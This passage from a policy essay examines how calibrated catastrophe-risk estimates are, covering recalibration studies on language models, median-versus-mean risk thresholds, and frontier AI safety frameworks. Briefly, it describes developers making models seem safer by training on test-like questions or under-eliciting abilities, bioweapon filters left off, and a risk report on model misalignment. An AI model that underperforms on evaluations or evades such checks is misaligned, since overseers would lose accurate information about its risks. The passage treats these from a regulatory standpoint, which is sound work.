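Conformal prediction produces a range of outcomes with a guaranteed chance of including the true one. Suppose a model predicts the size of radiation leaks, and an analyst knows how far each of 99 past leaks exceeded its prediction. She adds the largest of these excesses to the next prediction and uses the total as an upper limit. If the new leak is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 leaks was equally likely, it has at most a 1-in-100 chance of having the largest excess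 of all. The limit therefore holds with a probability of at least 99%, even if the model is poor. In general, with n past cases and a permitted failure rate of α, she uses the excess whose rank from the bottom is

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, she needs at least 9,999 past leaks. With fewer, no finite limit has the guarantee.

Exchangeability fails if the new leak comes from a different kind of reactor. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so it is almost uninformative about a yes-or-no catastrophe. If fewer than 1 project in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, a procedure that always predicts "no catastrophe" is right often enough to satisfy it.

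### Corrections tested on new kinds of question

Several studies from 2026 measured how well a correction works when the questions change. Dai and colleagues fitted corrections to language models' forecasts on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They tested the corrections on later questions from the same two platforms and on 3,208 questions from another market, Kalshi. The table gives the expected calibration error for forecasts by Qwen3-32B, an open model.

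| Correction | Familiar platforms | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 0.046 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression both helped on the familiar platforms but increased the error by about 50% on Kalshi. Testing them only on the familiar platforms would not have revealed this increase.

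Dai and colleagues' own method did better on Kalshi, perhaps because it uses the question as well as the stated forecast. A small language model takes both as input and produces a mixture of beta distributions for the event's probability. A beta distribution with parameters α and β has mean α/(α + β). The researchers kept both parameters above 1 to prevent overly extreme forecasts, so a mean of 1 in 10,000 requires a β of more than 9,999. Someone who started by treating every probability as equally likely would reach such a distribution only after about 10,000 cases without an event, and the researchers trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions of all kinds.

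Fitted temperatures don't transfer reliably to other data either. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on multiple-choice questions. They compared temperatures fitted to similar questions, temperatures fitted to other data, and their own method, CALM, also trained on other data.

| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from other data | CALM from other data |
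|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

The borrowed temperature made two of the four models worse. CALM improved all four by training the models themselves to spread their probabilities more evenly while still fitting the correct answers. But it cut Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, and when similar questions were available for fitting, temperature scaling was better calibrated than CALM on every model. CALM also assumes that the model is overconfident. On a yes-or-no question, spreading the probability more evenly means moving it towards 50%, which would raise a low estimate for a very rare event and seems a strange way to correct it.

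Regulators lack outcome data for catastrophes, so a recalibration method that needs none would be attractive. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, have a model answer each question twice and record only whether the two answers agree. They use these records to predict how often the model would agree with a given answer, and treat that rate as the model's confidence in the answer. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, the average calibration error fell from 0.197 for the models' raw token probabilities to 0.083. A simpler version, which applies isotonic regression to the token probabilities, reached 0.069. But when they fitted the simpler version to one set of mathematics problems and used it on another, it raised the error from 0.101 to 0.140. In the same test, the main version lowered the error slightly,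 from 0.101 to 0.095.

The method's mathematical guarantee covers how often the model's answers agree with each other, not how often they are right. It holds only if the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. Even then, the bound on the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of questions, so making it ten times smaller takes about a million times as many.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) builds calibration into training. The model states its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. The reward is higher the closer the first number is to the model's success rate over repeated attempts at that question, and the closer the second is to 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. After training on mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.028 on similar problems, compared with 0.059 for the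 best rival method.

| Test questions | Accuracy (7B model) | Error (7B model) | Error (30B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78% | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63% | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 38% | 0.093 | 0.025 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5% | 0.296 | 0.399 |

CALIBER did better than most rival methods on the unfamiliar questions, so the training carried over to some extent. But both models were worst calibrated on the questions they could hardly ever answer. A regulator would want them to be best calibrated on these questions, because a model can do the most harm by sounding sure about a subject it knows little about.

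### Training for the tail

All these tests measured average calibration. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* instead adds a penalty for errors in the tail to the usual training objective:

average CRPS + γ × (tail calibration error),

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers tried this on three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 weather stations in the UK, and counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, about 1 observation in 40, as extreme. With γ set to 5, the simplest model's tail calibration improved by 65%, but its overall calibration became 187% worse. In absolute terms the gain was larger than the loss, because the model had been well calibrated for ordinary winds and badly calibrated for strong ones.

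The results for neural networks were less consistent. The researchers trained 100 networks that differed only in the randomness of training. The networks had nearly identical overall scores, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were badly miscalibrated. The tail penalty improved average tail calibration by only 2%, while a scoring rule with extra weight on strong winds improved it by 49%. The researchers wanted to study higher thresholds, at which wind does more damage, but did not have enough data. They suggest that conformal prediction could be adapted to extremes, which would face the same shortage of data.

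### Recalibrating oneself

People can apply these corrections to their own beliefs. Roger White considers the idea in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), where treating someone as a thermometer means using their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. On the rule he examines, someone who concludes that p on the basis of her evidence should have

credence in p = her prior expected reliability about whether p.

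Philosophers call this view calibrationism. For example, a pilot might calculate that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then hear from ground control that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs judgement. If pilots in her condition reach the right conclusion 60% of the time, then under calibrationism her credence that she has enough fuel should be 60%. That seems wiser than remaining almost certain.

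But suppose the pilot has made a mistake, and her figures show that she will run out of fuel. Under the rule, she should still be 60% confident that she has enough. As Christensen notes, Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz discuss two principles, Guess Calibration and Evidential Calibration, and endorse the second. Evidential Calibration assigns the 60% to the conclusion that the evidence supports, whatever the person concluded, so the pilot should be 60% confident that she will run out. Sliwa and Horowitz defend this as a way of respecting all the evidence, including the fuel figures and the warning about her judgement.

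Miriam Schoenfield argues that calibrationists face a dilemma. If a person's credence depends only on her conclusion and her expected reliability, in many cases nothing else constrains what she may rationally believe. The pilot could misread every figure and still be rational, as long as she was only 60% confident. If her credence depends instead on what the evidence really supports, the view loses its motivation, because the pilot would have to know what the figures show even though the warning gave her a reason not to trust her own reading of them.

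Yoaav Isaacs objects that calibrationism commits the base-rate fallacy, which is to judge a case by the reliability of a test while ignoring how common the condition is. Suppose a reviewer correctly classifies 90% of dangerous projects and 90% of harmless ones, and 1 project in 10,000 is dangerous. If she concludes that a project is harmless, White's rule gives a 10% credence that it is dangerous. Bayes' theorem gives

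(0.0001 × 0.1) / (0.0001 × 0.1 + 0.9999 × 0.9) ≈ 1 in 90,000.

If she concludes that it is dangerous, White's rule gives a 90% credence in danger and Bayes' theorem gives about 1 in 1,100. If a reviewer does no better than a coin toss, White's rule gives her a 50% credence in danger whatever she concludes, while Bayes' theorem leaves her at 1 in 10,000. Isaacs's objection seems right about such cases, because someone who discovers that her judgement is worthless should return to what she would have believed without it, which is seldom 50%.

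A calibrationist can reply that "reliability" should mean how often the reviewer is right when she says "harmless", which here is about 99.999% of the time. The two calculations then agree, but only because this reliability already includes the base rate. For a catastrophe without precedent, she knows neither the base rate nor her reliability in this sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a related approach in which people treat themselves as measuring instruments and aim to be calibrated. In a version that uses a whole calibration curve, someone who learns that statements she gives credence x are true with frequency y changes her credence in them to y. The entry's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* add that the curve must be estimated for a particular person, statement and occasion, because reliability also varies with the method used. This brings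 back the reference class problem. A forecaster with no record on catastrophes also has no data for the relevant part of the curve.

She could average over the curves she thinks possible. Suppose she is 90% confident that her estimates of one in a million are right, and thinks that otherwise such events happen 1 time in 1,000. Her corrected credence is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 1 in 9,900,

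just above the legal limit. As with the correction for a flawed argument, nearly all of it comes from the second term. If she had guessed 1 in 10,000 there instead, the project would pass easily, and no score on her other forecasts could tell the regulator which guess was better.

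## Writing a catastrophe threshold when calibration cannot be shown

A regulator who cannot tell which guess is better still has to decide what a developer must show before going ahead. A limit of 1 in 10,000 doesn't settle this, because a developer who is unsure of the risk could honestly report several different numbers.

### The median and the mean

Suppose a developer's central estimate of the risk is 5 in 100,000, half the legal limit. It thinks the correct figure is equally likely to be higher or lower, so this is its median. Its uncertainty is a factor of ten at one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, which means that it gives about a 68% chance to the risk lying between 5 in a million and 5 in 10,000. If the estimates form a bell curve on that scale, then

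mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the natural logarithm of the factor, here ln 10 = 2.303. The mean is therefore about 14 times the median.

| Number compared with the limit | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 in 100,000 | passes |
| Mean | about 7 in 10,000 | fails |
| 95% upper bound | about 1 in 450 | fails |

Unlikely high values cause most of the gap. The developer gives only a 10% chance that the risk is above 1 in 1,000, but that 10% accounts for 84% of the mean.

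For a single decision, the mean is the right number, because it is the developer's credence that the catastrophe will happen. With the mean and the losses assumed at the start for the 1-in-10,000 rule, the expected loss is about 7 units for going ahead and 1 for halting. The median is a poor basis for a safety rule, because the developer could raise the highest tenth of its estimates to 1 in 2 without changing it. The median may still be closer to what people mean by someone's "true belief", as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

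The mean has a weakness too, because it depends heavily on how much uncertainty the developer claims. If the developer claimed a factor of three instead of ten, the mean would be 9 in 100,000 and the project would pass. A regulator would struggle to show that a factor of three was too narrow.

The gap also appears in surveys. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, cites a 2023 survey that asked AI experts how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. This gap reflects disagreement between experts rather than one developer's uncertainty, but a regulator who wants a single number must still choose between the median and the mean. When the survey asked about human *inability to control* AI causing the same outcomes, the median was 10%, although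 Dickens points out that this narrower event should be less likely.

### What the rule could require

The simplest rule would require an honest best estimate, and should specify that the estimate be a mean. This rule is easy to apply, but the regulator has to prove that a low estimate is dishonest or badly reasoned. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that developers would have an incentive to produce low estimates. A developer could do this without lying, by commissioning several estimates and submitting the lowest. If independent estimates scatter by a factor of ten, the lowest of five will typically be about 15 times below the middle of the range. When the estimate is too low, most of the harm falls on the people the project endangers.

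The law could instead require the developer to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. This is a heavy burden, because with the same factor-of-ten uncertainty, the median would have to be below about 1 in 440,000. Many safe projects would fail, each a loss of 1 unit. But an upper bound can also be less cautious than a mean. Suppose a developer is 96% confident that the risk is 1 in a million, but sees a 4% chance that its safety argument is flawed and the risk is 1 in 10. The project passes because its 95% upper bound is 1 in a million, even though its mean risk is about 1 in 250, forty times the limit. A developer could exploit this by keeping the probability of a serious flaw just below 5%.

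A regulator could also approve a procedure for making estimates, much as banking regulators approve a bank's model and then test it. Someone must first show that the procedure works, but after approval developers only have to follow it. The main advantage is that the regulator chooses the method before anyone knows which projects it will favour. Developers can still game it through the inputs, such as the list of past accidents they treat as relevant. An error in the procedure would also affect every project. If 1,000 projects passed with estimates just below a limit of 1 in 10,000, and the procedure understated every risk by a factor of ten, the expected number of catastrophes would be about one instead of 0.1.

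The regulator could ask for a range instead of choosing a single number. Suppose qualified experts give estimates from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. The most cautious rule acts on the highest estimate, so the project fails unless the developer can give good reasons to exclude that estimate. A compromise would give the highest estimate a weight of 10% and the lowest 90%, but the result is 1.009 in 10,000, which still narrowly fails. Both sides could manipulate the range by choosing the experts. The most cautious rule would probably stop most unprecedented projects, because someone qualified can usually be found who thinks the risk is high. That might be acceptable for a dangerous pathogen experiment, but it would be a serious loss for a technology that could prevent many deaths.

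Finally, the rule could replace the probability with something measurable, such as whether an AI model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer would have to test for this, and the regulator could repeat the tests. But a developer could make its model seem safer by training it on questions like those in the tests, or by putting too little effort into drawing out its full abilities. Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can modify.

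Measurable thresholds still require a risk estimate, because somebody must decide which test score corresponds to an unacceptable risk. But experts can make that estimate in public, before any particular company's project depends on it. This seems to be the best reason to prefer measurable thresholds, even though the estimate is no better calibrated.

### A confident developer and a careful one

The choice of rule also determines who is blamed. Suppose one developer sincerely believes that its project carries a one-in-a-million risk, mainly because none of its earlier products has failed, although a competent reading of its own files would support 1 in 1,000. The project ends safely. Another developer runs every test an expert would recommend, and its evidence supports its estimate of 1 in 50,000, but a fault that no available test could have found causes a catastrophe.

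| Standard | Confident developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-relative | complies | complies |
| Evidence-relative | violates | complies |
| Objective (judged by what happens) | complies | violates |

Only the evidence-relative standard distinguishes the careful developer from the lucky one in a way that a regulator could use before either project starts.

After a catastrophe, however, a careful developer will have trouble proving that it was careful. Suppose that before the catastrophe an investigator saw only a 1% chance that the evidence supported a risk of 1 in 100 rather than the developer's estimate of 1 in 50,000. A catastrophe is 500 times as likely at the higher risk, so by Bayes' theorem she should now think it about 83% likely that the developer's estimate was unsound. To protect careful developers, the law could require them to deposit their evidence with the regulator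 beforehand, so that investigators can judge the evidence the developer had at the time.

An objective standard could still be useful for deciding who pays for the damage. A developer that is liable for any disaster, whatever evidence it had, has a reason to look for cheap tests that the regulator hasn't thought of. This incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the developer owns, as it would in almost any catastrophe.

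### Whether governments should use these numbers

Estimates of extinction risk from AI often reach the public as bare figures, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases or by calculating it from a trusted theory. Astronomers can partly do both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use data from nuclear weapons tests to help estimate how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no comparable evidence or theory, so they can rely only on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

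They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. In their view, a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

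Defenders of forecasting reply that people who use words such as "negligible" are still making an estimate, but hiding it. One person might use the word for 1 in 1,000 and another for 1 in a billion, and neither would notice that they disagreed. Numbers also show how far new evidence has changed someone's mind. And if a person is repeatedly surprised by progress in AI, a record of her forecasts makes this hard to deny. These are good reasons to state probabilities in a debate, but they don't show that a particular probability is accurate enough to decide whether a project may go ahead.

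A reader's comment on the essay raises a more damaging objection. The essay also claims that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident of this. The reader adds that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. An unreliable estimate doesn't justify treating the risk as low, either. In the worked example, widening the uncertainty from a factor of three to a factor of ten raised the mean almost eightfold, though Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the median was also a guess.

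So the dispute is largely about the burden of proof. When neither side can justify a number, the project proceeds if the law requires evidence of danger and stops if the law requires evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's presumption of freedom is sensible when a mistake harms mainly the people who chose to take the risk, or when society can correct it. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe that would kill people who never agreed to the project.

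Another comment on the essay raises a problem that any threshold must address. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, which lowers the probability of extinction, but it would be absurd to use that low probability as a reason not to prepare. Estimates of AI risk likewise depend on what companies and governments will do about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build and control their models.

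A threshold should therefore specify which safeguards an estimate may assume, and someone should check that those safeguards are working. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were missing for eleven months, and that Anthropic revised an earlier verdict on its risks after finding the gap.

### When the size of the loss matters

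A limit on the probability of catastrophe does not limit how bad the catastrophe might be. Nassim Taleb, a writer and former options trader, and Philip Tetlock, whose research introduced the term "superforecaster", debated this issue. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock and two colleagues defended the use of yes-or-no forecasts to learn about extreme risks. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that skill at such forecasts reveals very little about losses with a "fat tail", where a few extreme cases can account for most of the total.

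Let P_x be the probability that a loss exceeds x. Losses above a threshold K then contribute

K × P_K + ∫_K^∞ P_x dx

to the expected loss. The first term counts every such loss as if it were exactly K, and the integral adds the amount by which losses exceed K. In many fat-tailed distributions, P_x is proportional to x^(−α) for large x. When α is above 1, the whole expression equals

K × P_K × α/(α − 1).

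Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of killing more than 1,000 people. Accidents of that size contribute 15 expected deaths if the tail exponent α is 3, and 110 if α is 1.1. A forecaster who says 1% is right in both cases, so her calibration on this question can't show which α is correct. When α is 1 or less, expected deaths are infinite. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for pandemics and wars. Capping deaths at the world population makes the expected number finite, but it then depends mostly on the very largest events.

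A small error in a probability can produce a large error in the loss. When losses follow a power law with tail exponent α, the loss that has a probability P of being exceeded is proportional to P^(−1/α). If the probability is half what it should be, the corresponding loss is 26% too large when α is 3, and four times what it should be when α is 0.5.

Tetlock's side also challenged Taleb to disclose how well his strategies for profiting from market crashes had performed. Taleb's side replied that one track record doesn't prove a general point, and asked why superforecasters weren't rich if they were so good. They also doubted that refining an estimate of the chance of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

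Taleb and colleagues are right that a probability cannot replace an estimate of severity, but it still matters because the expected loss depends on it. If a safeguard reduces P_K tenfold without changing the shape of the tail, the expected loss from such accidents also falls tenfold. They reply that the shape may change too, so that large losses become rarer but worse. A regulator could allow for this by setting probability limits for several sizes of loss, such as 1 in 10,000 for more than 1,000 deaths and a much lower limit for more than a million. Their objection is weaker for human extinction, because the number of deaths hardly varies.

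Given the limits that Tetlock and his colleagues conceded, a regulator could use yes-or-no forecasts for the steps that might lead to a disaster and ask other specialists how bad the disaster could become.

### What AI thresholds currently require

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds, which combine a probability with a size of loss. Such a threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk were unreliable. They therefore recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions and using risk thresholds to help set them.

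Other work was similarly cautious. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on discussions connected with the AI Action Summit in Paris, warns against drawing a simple analogy with the numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts and held a public consultation because it was still unclear which thresholds were appropriate and how to set them.

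Companies had already begun to write their own thresholds. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many then published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a threshold in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as the point at which a model needs closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. This role is weaker than that of the 1-in-10,000 rule, which determines whether a project may proceed.

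Most of these thresholds concern capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a framework from xAI that uses scores on public benchmarks of dangerous capabilities. Another company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. The company promises to stop development if it cannot reduce that risk. Benchmark scores are easy to check but may have little to do with real harm. The "uniquely enable" test is more closely related to harm, but applying it takes more judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticises "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model gives to someone making a biological weapon, as too vague to enforce consistently.

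The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a probability threshold. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. They must also define measurable levels of risk based on capabilities, and may add risk estimates to these definitions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets no numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Another threshold is a doubling of the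 rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Anthropic has revised that definition twice since February 2026 and admits that it has been hard to apply.

The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, but it also decides whether it has met that burden. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement, although its board and an independent trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside review is required only in some circumstances. Anthropic has also become less willing to promise a halt. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now says it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, because less careful rivals might then set the pace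 of development. If so, the loss from halting one company's project could be far greater than the 1 unit assumed in the illustrative rule.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor the EU code requires evidence that the people or models estimating a risk are calibrated. Anthropic's latest assessment, the *Risk Report* (August 2026), would also be hard to score because it states its main conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, explains that the report divides the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, into several parts, each the product of three factors. For misalignment it has already observed, Anthropic rates one factor "high" and the other two "low". If "high" means nearly certain and "low" could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, the product is between 1 in a million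 and 1 in 100, so a regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 could not tell whether the model passed.

Outside reviewers can examine the reasoning behind a risk estimate even when they cannot test the estimate itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

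The value of such a review depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the company's own report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, auditing and evaluators embedded in AI companies. Embedded evaluators could check whether safeguards were switched on and whether a developer had omitted inconvenient tests from its file, which a calibration score would not show.
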